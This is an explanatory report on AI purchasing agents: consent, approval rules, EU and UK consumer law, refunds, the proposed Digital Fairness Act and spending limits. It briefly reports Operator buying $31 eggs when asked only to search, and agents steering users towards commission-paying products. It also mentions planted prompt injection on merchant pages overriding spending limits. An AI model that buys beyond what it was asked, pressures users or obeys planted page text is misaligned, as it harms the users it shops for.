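# How AI purchasing agents should handle consent, spending limits, refunds and withdrawal rights

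## How an AI agent makes a purchase

A purchasing agent is an AI system that can select goods or services and place or pay for an order on someone's behalf. For example, it might choose a pair of running shoes, fill in the delivery address and pay. A chatbot that only recommends shoes is not a purchasing agent. The user is the person or company the agent buys for, the agent provider is the company that offers the agent to the user, and the merchant is the business that sells the goods or services. EU law calls the merchant a "trader", a term that can also cover the agent provider.

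AI purchasing agents have only recently become available to shoppers. In September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began letting US users buy from sellers on the marketplace Etsy without leaving the chat, according to the industry review State of AI. Consumer law and the rules for card payments are decades older, and most of the difficulties with consent, budgets and refunds arise because the agents have to work under them.

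### One order, from request to return

Suppose a user types "Get me road running shoes, size 43, under €120, here by Friday." The request doesn't specify whether the €120 includes delivery or whether last year's model would do. The agent can ask or guess, and agents often guess badly. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes an exercise in which the card network Visa sent 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips per agent. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask basic questions, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

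Next, the agent collects candidates from search engines, merchants' pages or product feeds (files in which a merchant lists stock, sizes and prices for other computers to read) and narrows them down to one pair. Much of what it reads at this stage comes from merchants trying to sell shoes.

The agent then puts the pair in a basket and the merchant's system works out the total. The full price, including delivery, tax and any extras, often appears only at this point. A €115 pair with €6.90 for delivery comes to €121.90, which is over the budget.

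A user can approve a purchase in two ways. In a confirmed purchase, the user expressly approves the specific order before the agent places it. In an autonomous purchase, the agent places the order without further approval, within limits the user set earlier. Some payment systems store those limits in a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised.

To pay, the agent submits card details or a stand-in number that works only for this purchase. The merchant's payment processor, such as Stripe, sends the request through the card network to the card issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. The issuer may ask the cardholder to prove who they are, for instance by tapping "approve" in a banking app, before it accepts or declines the payment. The merchant then ships the shoes with a carrier, which may or may not deliver them on Friday. If they are too tight, the user or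 the agent tells the merchant and sends them back, and the refund returns through the processor and card network to the issuer.

Some of these parties have no contract with each other. The user has a contract of sale with the merchant, a service contract with the agent provider and a card agreement with the issuer. The merchant has a contract with its payment processor but may have no dealings with the agent provider. The agent has no contract with anyone. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, an AI system has no legal personality under English law and cannot be a party to a sale. The sale binds the user only if the agent acted within its actual authority, or within the authority it appeared to have. If an independent agent orders size 34 instead of 43, the company whose software made the mistake is usually not a party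 to the sale.

### Web pages, protocols and shop assistants

Some agents operate the merchant's website as a person would. The agent reads an image of the page or its underlying code, finds the size menu and the checkout button, clicks, types the address, and checks what the page shows next. This can work in shops that have made no arrangements for agents, though it may fail at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The merchant often can't tell what is visiting. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified disclosure of identity. The figure comes from the security company Arkose Labs, which observed banking, gaming, technology and travel sites between July and September 2026, so it may not hold exactly for shoe shops.

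Other agents order without loading a web page. They use a protocol, an agreed format for messages between computers. OpenAI and Stripe built the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google has the Universal Commerce Protocol. In outline, the agent's system sends the item, size and address, and the merchant's system returns a total and the delivery options. The agent's system then sends a means of payment and receives an order number. This works only if the merchant has adopted the protocol.

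The remaining form is the merchant's own assistant, such as Walmart's Sparky, which runs inside the shop's site or app and draws on its catalogue. Because the merchant also provides the agent, it is easier to say who is responsible for a mistake. But the advice is harder to trust, since a business that also sells or promotes products has a built-in incentive to steer its agent towards them, as the law professor Busch (2026) warns in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*. Shoppers seem untroubled by this. Pinsent Masons cites research by the consultancy Bain in which consumers placed three times more trust in retailers' own agents than in outside ones.

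EU law regulates parts of an online sale through what appears on the screen. The merchant must label the order button so that the consumer knows a click means paying. Since 19 June 2026, it must also provide a withdrawal function, an online button or link for undoing the purchase. An agent that operates web pages can find and click both, but when an agent orders through a protocol, there is no page to show them. Busch concludes that protocol orders make compliance with such rules "structurally impossible" and raises the idea of a "withdrawal API", a machine-readable counterpart to the withdrawal button.

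"Impossible" is a little strong, since a merchant could send the notice as text inside the message, and the agent provider could show it to the user next to its own button. But the agent provider would then decide what the user sees, and legislators wrote the button rules for merchants. Mixed arrangements avoid this problem by sending the buyer to the merchant's own checkout. Pinsent Masons notes that the French supermarket chain Carrefour, for example, lets users fill a basket inside ChatGPT and then passes it to Carrefour's existing website for payment.

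Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, covers agent orders at merchants whose orders the fraud-prevention company screens. The share placed through shops' own pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September 2026 to 80% in the week of 23 November, whereas Busch expects protocols to replace browsing. The main cause is probably Muse, the page-operating agent that Meta introduced in September, which placed 53% of the agent orders on that network by late November. Protocol orders very likely grew too, since the total rose sixteenfold over roughly the same period. Another popular release could reverse the shift, so a rule that works for only one of the two routes would be risky.

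### Four ways to get money back

The shoes have arrived and the user wants the money back. What the user can demand, and from whom, depends on why.

If the shoes are fine but the user doesn't like them, the right of withdrawal applies. It lets a consumer cancel a distance purchase within a set period without giving a reason. Consumers in the EU and the UK have this legal right for most online orders. US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping, so an American buyer depends on the shop's returns policy.

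The user has a remedy for faulty or missing goods only if the merchant failed to supply what it sold, for example if a shoe's sole peels off after a month or the parcel never arrives. Depending on the country and the timing, the merchant then owes a repair, a replacement, a price reduction or a refund.

The merchant may also have signed the user up for a running club at €9 a month. Cancelling a continuing contract like this ends it for the future, but doesn't by itself refund the months already paid or affect the shoe purchase.

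In a chargeback, the card issuer reverses a card payment after a dispute. The issuer applies the card network's rules, and the merchant can contest the claim with evidence. The outcome determines who ends up with the card payment, but a merchant that loses may still argue that the user owes it the price.

| Remedy | Who grants it | Ground | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Merchant, by law in the EU and UK | None needed | Normally 14 days from delivery of goods |
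| Remedy for faulty or missing goods | Merchant | Goods defective, not as described or not delivered | EU: faults that appear within at least two years. UK: 30 days to reject for a full refund, longer for repair or replacement. US: varies by state and warranty |
| Cancellation of a continuing contract | Merchant or service provider | The contract's terms or a statutory right to end it | Usually any time, subject to notice or a minimum term |
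| Chargeback | Card issuer, under card network rules | For example, no authorisation, no delivery, or goods not as described | Often about 120 days, depending on network and reason |

All four can begin with the same instruction, "sort this out and get my money back", so an agent can easily pick the wrong one. An agent that files a chargeback over shoes that are just too tight has to allege something false, such as a defect or a missing authorisation, when a withdrawal would have been enough. An agent that reports a fault on day ten may start an unnecessary argument about evidence. Careless disputes also hurt merchants. Pinsent Masons warns that payment providers may flag or blacklist a shop with unusually high chargeback volumes, and that some consumers may blame the agent to reverse purchases they regret.

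### The assumption of a human buyer

Consumer law and card rules were written for a human buyer who reads the terms, decides and clicks. Busch calls EU consumer law "human-centric" and observes that lawyers often leave its premise unstated because it seems so obvious that humans make the purchasing decisions. Pinsent Masons notes that card schemes also built their rules around the cardholder's direct involvement, and that orders from agents fit badly into the existing procedures for authorising a payment.

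A UK merchant must tell the consumer about cancellation rights and returns before the sale. If an agent is doing the shopping, the notice may reach only the agent. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks this is probably not enough, and suggests that merchants require agents to confirm that the human has understood the notice. This is cautious advice to clients, not a court ruling, and a merchant that doesn't know the visitor is an agent would probably struggle to follow it.

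Agents should be compared with real shoppers, who tend to be overwhelmed by long lists of compulsory information, as Busch points out. An agent can process all of that information and pick out what matters to the user, so a delegated purchase could be better informed than a direct one. This requires the agent to act on what it reads. If returning a pair of shoes costs €15, for example, the agent has to tell the user before placing the order.

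How badly the old assumption fails depends mostly on whether the user has to approve each purchase. If so, a human still reads something and agrees to it, even if it is a summary written by the agent provider's software. When the agent buys autonomously, the user's last decision may have been a spending limit set weeks earlier. Busch suggests that the law may have to give more weight to the moment when the user configures the agent. Busch also finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law on whether the user, agent provider or merchant bears the loss if the agent then buys the wrong thing.

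### How much agents buy

AI agents account for little spending so far. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same weekend in 2025, which puts the agents' share at roughly 0.05%, though the comparison mixes two years. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes an estimate from Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the consultancy Accenture Song, that agents made under 1% of all US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

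Agent orders are growing fast from a tiny base. On Forter's network, agent orders over the long weekend were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, and the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

Much larger figures usually measure something other than purchases inside a chat. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in visits to US shops from people who clicked a link in an AI tool. The software company Salesforce attributed about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025 to the "influence" of AI and agents, a figure that State of AI distinguishes from purchases inside a chat.

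Forecasters expect rapid growth but disagree on the figures. Oteh thinks agents could make 10% of those US holiday purchases as early as 2027. Pinsent Masons cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that agents will account for 10% to 20% of US online spending by 2030.

Whether either comes true depends partly on how much people are willing to let AI do. Among online shoppers surveyed for Visa Acceptance Solutions (2026), 48% had used AI to research their latest purchase. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*, which describes that survey of 5,241 consumers in the US, Brazil and the UAE, reports that trust fell as the agent got closer to payment and that consumers wanted the right to approve. When Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers in January whether they would let AI make purchase decisions, no more than 11% were willing, even for cheap categories such as household supplies.

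## Establishing what the user wants and when to ask

Before an agent can check a basket against a request, it has to turn the request into conditions that the basket either meets or fails. Few requests are written that way. If a user types "We need a new kettle, nothing fancy, about €40, before the weekend," hundreds of kettles would fit, including many that the user would send back.

### Turning a request into a checkable order

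For the kettle, a workable specification might look like this:

| Part of the order | What the user typed | What the agent can fill in | When it should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | "a new kettle, nothing fancy" | Electric, about 1.7 litres, no temperature settings | Something suggests a kettle for the hob |
| Quantity | "a" | One | The shop sells only multipacks |
| Total price | "about €40" | At most €40, with delivery and tax | Nothing suitable costs that little |
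| Merchant | Nothing | A shop the user has bought from before | Only unfamiliar sellers have stock |
| Delivery | "before the weekend" | Friday at the latest, to the home address | No shop promises Friday |
| Substitutes | Nothing | Another colour of the same model | The chosen model sells out after the user has approved it |
| Returnability | Nothing | At least 14 days to return it | The sale is final |

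The agent can fill a gap when it has good evidence of the answer, or when a wrong guess would do little harm. For example, an earlier order shows the delivery address, and nearly everyone who asks for "a kettle" wants one kettle. The agent should ask when the answer depends on something only the user knows and a mistake would cause harm, such as the name on a passport or a food allergy. It should also ask when the user's conditions can't all be met. If no kettle under €40 arrives by Friday, the user has to choose between the price and the date, because the agent can't tell from the request which matters more.

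Agents should treat limits more strictly than preferences. "Under €120" in the running-shoe request was a limit, so the agent has no authority to accept a total of €121.90. "About €40" is vaguer, but it is still safest to read it as a ceiling. Asking before spending €43 barely inconveniences a user who would happily have paid it, whereas buying without asking leaves a user who meant €40 with an unwelcome bill. Payment systems can enforce a maximum price, but they can't verify that the agent understood the user's limit.

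"Nothing fancy" is harder because no field in a merchant's catalogue corresponds to it. The agent has to translate the phrase into criteria it can check and show them to the user. A good approval screen therefore lists the agent's guesses separately from the user's own words. It should also take the model, price and return terms from the merchant's basket, not the agent's notes. If an agent has misread a request for a hob kettle, its summary will repeat the mistake, and a user who sees "kettle, €38, Friday" may well approve it.

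### How often agents misread instructions

Like Visa's exercise, in which 43% of the shopping trips failed, controlled tests from 2025 found that agents often fail. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 91 tasks across four simulated online shops built from real product listings. The best configurations completed 75% of the basic tasks, such as finding a named product or checking out, but only 53% of the advanced ones, which included handling vague requirements and choosing a suitable substitute. The agents ran on models from the first half of 2025, so current agents would probably do better on both sets. The gap between the sets is the more useful result, because ordinary shopping requests look more like the advanced tasks.

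An agent could close that gap by asking the right questions. Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *UserBench*, where simulated users planning a trip reveal their preferences gradually and often indirectly. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time. Even the most advanced models uncovered fewer than 30% of the users' preferences through their questions. Simulated users may be more evasive than real ones, but real people often discover what they want only when they see an option they dislike.

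An agent can also understand a request but go beyond it. *Operator System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's tests of Operator, an early agent that worked in a web browser. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 harmful errors on 100 sample tasks. Five were irreversible or potentially severe, including an order for the wrong food. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before risky actions, and it did so 92% of the time on a set of 607 tasks involving such actions.

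The other 8% matters when the action is a purchase. The *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported one such case in *I let ChatGPT's new "agent" manage my life* (2025). He asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and it bought a dozen on Instacart for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. A $35 spending limit would not have stopped the purchase, even though Fowler had only asked the agent to find eggs.

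### A rule for asking

An agent that asked about everything would make no unapproved purchases, but it would be barely quicker than shopping in person. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz treated this as a problem of expected costs in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a paper about when software should act, ask or do nothing. Applied to shopping, the idea gives a short rule. Let *p* be the chance that the order is wrong, *L* the loss the user can't recover if it is, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask when

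*p* × *L* > *c*.

The loss *L* is usually much smaller than the price. If the kettle is wrong, the user sends it back, recovers the €38 and loses perhaps €8 on return postage. With a 4% chance of error, the expected loss is 0.04 × €8 = €0.32. But a wrong date on a non-refundable €400 flight loses the whole fare. Even if the agent errs on only 2% of flights, the expected loss is 0.02 × €400 = €8.

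Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's attention and the user values an hour at €15, so each question costs €0.50. The agent should buy the kettle without asking, but ask before booking the flight. It would have to be wrong about kettles more than 6.25% of the time for a question to be worthwhile. For flights, one error in 800 bookings is enough to justify asking every time.

The agent can also reduce *L* instead of asking. If another shop sells the same kettle for 20 cents more and pays for returns, buying there nearly eliminates the risk for less than a question costs. This works less well for the flight, because a flexible fare would cost €40 extra to remove an expected loss of €8, and a €0.50 question removes most of that loss.

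For repeat orders, the expected loss should include every delivery a mistake would affect. If the agent has misunderstood which coffee pods fit the machine, it will probably order the wrong ones every week until somebody notices. With a 4% chance of that misunderstanding and four wrong deliveries at €8 each, the expected loss is €1.28. This is a reason to ask before the first order but not before later ones.

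All of this counts only money. The wrong cake for a child's birthday is cheap to refund, but the refund doesn't help much. The wrong dose of a medicine can do harm that no refund would cover. For such purchases, an agent needs either a high figure for *L* or a fixed list of things it never buys without approval.

### Tired users and overconfident agents

The rule assumes that a user who is asked will catch the mistake. If the user catches only half of all mistakes, the value of asking halves, to €0.16 for the kettle and €4 for the flight. Asking about the flight remains worthwhile as long as the user would spot at least one error in sixteen. But the user may catch far fewer than that if the agent has already asked about washing-up liquid, batteries and socks that morning. Because of this confirmation fatigue, an unnecessary question about a kettle interrupts the user and also makes them less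 likely to catch a mistake when the next important question comes.

The best recent evidence comes from programming. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove that users stopped reading the requests, since most may have been fine, but Anthropic treated approval fatigue as a safety problem and built an automatic classifier to make some of the decisions. Its earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems. That is harder to do with purchases, because the user may not notice a problem until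 the parcel arrives.

People don't ignore every warning, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed over 25 million browser security warnings. Google Chrome users clicked past 70% of the warnings about a site's encryption certificate, which often appeared on harmless sites, but fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. Rare warnings about serious dangers still got attention, so a purchasing agent has good reason to ask questions rarely.

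Poor estimates of *p* are a harder problem, because an agent that overestimates its own reliability will stay silent when it should ask. If it puts the risk of buying the wrong kettle at 2% and the true figure is 10%, it calculates an expected loss of €0.16 when the real one is €0.80. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues (2023) asked several language models how confident they were in their answers. The models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, well above their actual accuracy. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a provider with better data, such as how many past kettle orders users returned or complained about, should use that instead of the agent's own figure. At the 43% failure rate in Visa's exercise, the expected loss on the kettle would be €3.44, and the agent should ask every time.

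Users may also disagree with the rule, which treats questions as a burden, while many people seem to regard them as part of the service. Most consumers in the Gartner survey wouldn't let AI decide even on household supplies, which are low-stakes purchases. The agent should ask such users before every order, even when the rule wouldn't call for it. Their preference may change with experience, as it did for many Claude Code users, so the agent should make the setting easy to find later. Users can also choose fewer questions than the rule would produce, within limits, some of which the law already sets.

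### Article 8(2) and the duty to pay

The main EU rule on confirming an online order is Article 8(2) of the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive. The merchant must show the main features of the goods and the total price directly before the consumer orders. It must also ensure that the consumer "explicitly acknowledges that the order implies an obligation to pay". If the consumer orders with a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. A consumer is not bound by the contract if the merchant breaks these rules. The UK kept the same requirement in regulation 14 of its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013.

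EU judges apply the rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a man reserved hotel rooms on Booking.com by clicking a button whose German label meant "complete booking", and the hotel charged him €2,240 for not turning up. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that courts must judge whether the label was clear enough from the words on the button alone, ignoring explanations elsewhere on the page.

Nobody knows yet whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement. The directive defines a consumer as a natural person, which software is not. On that literal reading, the user hasn't acknowledged anything, so the order isn't binding. The opposite reading relies on ordinary contract law, which often attributes a declaration to the person who arranged for it. A user who sets up an agent and tells it to buy shoes has arranged for the click. The rule's purpose gives this view some support, because the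 button exists to stop people from committing to pay without realizing it, and anyone who types "buy" and a budget expects to pay. But this reasoning doesn't cover Fowler, who asked for a search, because a request to search doesn't acknowledge a duty to pay.

In practice, the answer depends on how the user approves the purchase. If the agent shows the user a screen with the full total and a button marked "Buy now and pay €38", the user has personally acknowledged the duty to pay, though on the agent provider's screen rather than the merchant's. The merchant is still legally responsible and may be unable to check what that screen looked like. With an autonomous purchase, the only human acknowledgement is the instruction the user gave when setting up the agent, before any specific price was known. A cautious merchant would want to refuse such orders or require confirmation, if it could recognise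 them.

US federal law has no general button rule of this kind. Under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound. So the question in the US is whether the agent's action can be attributed to the user. A recent ruling on a related question favours attributing it to the user. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry in Legal 500, reports that a federal appeals court lifted an order Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. The court reasoned, on the evidence it had so far, that a shopper who sends an agent to Amazon's site is the one accessing it. The case concerned computer-access law, so it doesn't settle who has agreed to a sale.

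### What the Digital Fairness Act proposal would require

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Its main purpose is to replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and its 27 national versions with a single law. It would also add rules on subjects such as deceptive design and subscriptions. Three of its articles deal directly with purchasing agents.

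Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without human intervention. The definition depends on what the software can do, so it still covers a system when the user approves every purchase. It also doesn't depend on the EU's separate definition of AI. The law firm Bristows, whose analysis appears in Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, says the definition could therefore cover simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A program that reorders printer ink whenever the cartridge runs low might count.

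**Article 26** places duties on any trader that offers such a system to consumers. This covers independent agents as well as a shop's own assistant. As Legal 500 and Dolejš describe it, the article works as follows:

- On first use, the consumer must actively choose one of three levels of confirmation. The agent asks about every contract, asks only about contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, or doesn't ask at all.
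- The criteria can include a maximum price or a date on which the choice expires.
- The provider must offer tools for these settings that are easy to find and understand, and the consumer can change the choice at any time.
- The provider must confirm the choice on a durable medium, meaning a form the consumer can keep and consult later, such as an email.
- When the agent asks for approval, it must first give the key pre-contractual information, including the price and the merchant's identity.
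- If the provider has a conflict of interest, the agent must disclose it and ask, whatever level the consumer chose. This is Article 26(4)(b).

Article 26 does not cover financial services, so its duties would not apply to an agent that compares and buys insurance, however large the premium. If an agent paid for a laptop with an instalment loan, Article 26 would probably cover the laptop but not the loan.

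The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the proposal, add that a consumer who uses an agent doesn't waive any consumer rights, even at the level with no confirmation. That would prevent a merchant from arguing that someone who bought through an agent gave up the right to return goods.

Article 27 eases the information duties where both sides of a transaction are automated. That would suit protocol orders, which have no page for a notice. But negotiators should consider how this applies to fully autonomous agents, because the consumer then sees no approval request and the merchant has a lighter duty to inform. Unless the final text is drafted carefully, nobody may be responsible for making sure that a human can find the return terms.

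The three levels fit the rule for asking fairly well, but a maximum price is a poor criterion. If a user requires confirmation above €100, the agent would ask before buying a €400 laptop that the shop takes back free of charge, but it would buy a non-refundable €60 concert ticket without asking. With a 2% chance of error, the expected loss is €1.20 for the ticket and close to zero for the laptop. Maximum price is just one example of a permitted criterion, so providers could offer a more useful one, such as "ask me if I can't get my money back".

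The level a user chooses at first use may also stay in place longer than it should. New users haven't yet seen the agent make mistakes, and they tend to pick whatever finishes the setup fastest. An expiry date helps because it makes them choose again after they have seen some orders arrive.

### Agents with a stake in the sale

Agent providers need revenue, and merchants are an obvious source. A provider that takes 5% of each sale earns €2 on a €40 kettle and €3.50 on a €70 one. Even if every merchant pays the same percentage, so that no shop has an advantage, the provider earns more when the user buys the more expensive kettle and nothing when the user decides to keep the old one.

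A request for approval can itself pressure the user to buy. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, a law firm's analysis of UK law, gives the example of a false countdown timer next to the request to authorise a purchase. It notes that providers may have a motive for such tactics if they take a percentage of sales. Asking for confirmation therefore doesn't automatically protect users, and they need to know before they approve a purchase if the provider profits from it.

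Article 26(4)(b) applies when the provider has a conflict of interest, either because someone pays it to propose a contract or because of its other ties to the merchant. The recitals give sponsored suggestions and a merchant's product preferences as examples. William Fry, in the Legal 500 article, compares this to a human agent's duty of loyalty and points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy within its limits without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask whenever a contract involved a conflict.

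That is a strong incentive to charge users instead of merchants, but the clause could also backfire. An agent that earns commission from nearly every shop would disclose a conflict with nearly every order. Users who had turned off confirmation would be asked to confirm constantly, and they would tire of the disclosures as they do of cookie banners. The disclosure would be more useful with a comparison, such as "We earn €3.50 on this kettle. The closest match that pays us nothing costs €31."

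The clause also seems to prevent a shop's own assistant from ever buying autonomously. A supermarket's agent has an obvious interest in selling the supermarket's goods. If that interest alone counts as a conflict, an automatic weekly milk order from the supermarket would need approval every time. If it doesn't, the assistant could favour the products with the highest margin without telling the user. The recital on product preferences suggests a compromise, in which the assistant must disclose and ask when the merchant has a reason to favour one product over another.

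### Approving every order or delegating

Judging by the survey for Visa Acceptance Solutions, many consumers think a human should approve every order. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the risks to people grow with the control they hand over. Approving each order would have saved Fowler $31.43. It is also legally simple, because a person has seen and accepted the price, which satisfies the purpose of Article 8(2) and leaves a record if there is a dispute.

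*Algorithmic Consumers* (Gal and Elkin-Koren, 2017) argues that software which chooses and buys for people can search more widely and avoid the biases that marketing exploits. A final human check would bring some of those biases back. Busch's observation that agents can process terms that overwhelm human readers also supports delegation, as does the idea of giving legal weight to the moment when the user configures the agent.

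The time spent on approvals also adds up. A household that places 200 small orders a year and takes two minutes to approve each one spends 6 hours and 40 minutes, worth €100 at the earlier rate. If every order has the same expected loss as the kettle, €0.32, these approvals would prevent at most €64 of losses.

Defenders of approval can answer that this result depends entirely on the 4% error rate. At the rate in Visa's exercise, errors in 200 unchecked orders would cost €688. They can also point out that users learn little from errors that are hard to notice, such as when the agent buys a slightly worse product at a slightly higher price each time. Supporters of delegation reply that tired users miss such errors too when approving orders. Both sides are probably right, which suggests that checking a sample of past orders would catch more errors than tapping to approve each new one.

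For now, the evidence favours approval as the default for most purchases, with delegation for repeat orders and cheap, returnable goods. Agents still make too many errors to be trusted with more, but this argument will weaken as they improve. It will hold much longer for non-refundable purchases, since an error rate of one in 800 is enough to justify asking the user about the flight.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. The same objection applies to both approval screens and autonomy settings, since each requires the consumer to make a good decision on a screen the provider designed. The alternative is to put more duties on the provider, such as a cautious default or a requirement to buy only refundable goods unless the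 user chooses otherwise. The conflict-of-interest clause does this in part, since the user can't switch it off, but it still ends in a question to the user.

### Whether to legislate now

The proposal is not law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). They have to agree on a text before it can take effect, and either could change or delete Article 26. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force. According to the timetable in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), published in the collection of expert comments *Digitalregeln*, the whole act should be binding by 2030 at the latest.

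A breach of the new duties would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, so agent providers would have a strong financial reason to take the confirmation settings seriously.

Consumer groups had asked for something like this before the proposal appeared. The Portuguese organisation DECO (2025) wanted the law to clarify what "consent" and "automated contract" mean. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European federation of consumer groups, listed clearer rules on AI contracting among its main demands. Busch thinks the proposal fills a gap left by the EU's AI Act and its platform law, and counts the agent rules among its most important parts. But Busch has a connection to the proposal, as Dolejš reports that the Commission's impact assessment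 draws on Busch's own research on AI agents.

The UK has taken the opposite course. According to the law firm TLT, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds that existing consumer law can already deal with the risks of AI agents. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) summarises the principle that businesses are responsible for their AI agents as they are for their human ones. This works well against a provider that lies to its users. But the guidance isn't legally binding, and because it is mainly about businesses whose agents deal with customers, it gives much less help with an agent that works for the customer.

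Industry groups object to the EU act more broadly. A joint letter published by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) argued in March that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found the evidence base insufficiently robust. The board's opinion dates from October 2024 and concerned the earlier review of EU consumer law, so it can't have assessed the agent rules in the November proposal. IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom ist nicht überzeugt vom Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the German digital association Bitkom is also unconvinced by the act. The German online retailers' association bevh complains in APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026) that vague terms will create legal uncertainty, but its example is the targeting of advertisements at vulnerable customers, not purchasing agents.

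Uncertainty is a weak argument against the agent rules in particular, because merchants already face plenty of it under Article 8(2). A better argument for waiting is that agents still make a tiny share of purchases, and lawmakers could lock in the wrong design. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal respects technological neutrality and protects consumers well when AI agents are involved.

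The Commission estimates that the whole package could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year. That figure covers everything from deceptive design to subscription traps and includes the value of lost time, so it is little help in judging the agent rules. The timetable is a better reason to start now, because even with a quick agreement Article 26 would not take effect until about 2028, when agents may be placing far more orders than they do today. Parliament and Council could reduce the risk of a bad design by keeping the conflict-of-interest duty and the free choice of confirmation level, and leaving the details of the settings to guidance that the Commission can revise. They would also need to specify whether an agent's click counts as the consumer's acknowledgement under Article 8(2), since the proposal seems to leave this open.

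## Spending limits and proof of authority

If Article 26 became law, a user could let an agent place orders of up to, say, €120 without asking. How well this works depends on where the agent provider implements the limit.

### Limits inside and outside the model

The easiest place to set a spending limit is in the agent's instructions, with a sentence such as "Never spend more than €120." The language model chooses its next action based on that sentence, the user's request, the product pages and its own earlier steps. It will probably obey the limit most of the time, but it may compare it with the price before delivery, mistake pounds for euros or lose track of the instruction in a long session. Hidden instructions on a merchant's page may also override the limit. If any of this happens, the payment still goes through.

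It is safer to enforce the limit in ordinary code that runs between the model and the payment system. Before each payment, the code compares the total with €120 and refuses anything higher. It makes the same comparison every time and never reads the product page, so nothing written there can change the result. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, is built around this separation. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, meaning text planted where an agent will take it for instructions. The documentation therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the user's own.

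Like an approval screen, the code has to take the total from the merchant's basket, not the agent's notes. The agent also mustn't have another way to pay. If an agent that operates web pages has the user's full card number, it can enter that number at any checkout and bypass the provider's limit. A virtual card solves this because it has a separate number with its own limit, which the issuer enforces wherever the agent uses it. For now, virtual cards may protect more people than any protocol, because most agent orders on Forter's network go through shops' own pages, which usually have nowhere to submit a mandate.

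### What each kind of limit misses

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per order | At most €120 | Three orders of €110 in one afternoon |
| Cumulative | At most €300 a month | One useless purchase for €290 |
| Merchant | Only these two shops | The wrong item from the right shop |
| Category | Only groceries | A gift card from a supermarket |
| Expiry | Valid for 48 hours | A bad order in the first hour |
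| Recurring | Once a month, at most 12 times | A price rise that stays within the amount limit |

A limit per order and a limit per month complement each other fairly well, but category limits are weaker than they sound. Card networks give each merchant a category code, so an issuer can restrict a card to grocery shops. But the code applies to the whole shop, and many supermarkets also sell televisions. To restrict the goods themselves, somebody has to check the list of items being bought, which the issuer normally doesn't receive.

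Cumulative limits are the hardest to enforce because somebody has to keep a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first order costs $70. If the next two cost $90 and $100, the total is still within the limit, but a fourth order of $60 brings it to $320. A system that checks each payment separately won't detect the overrun. If the agent alternates between two cards, neither issuer sees the whole total.

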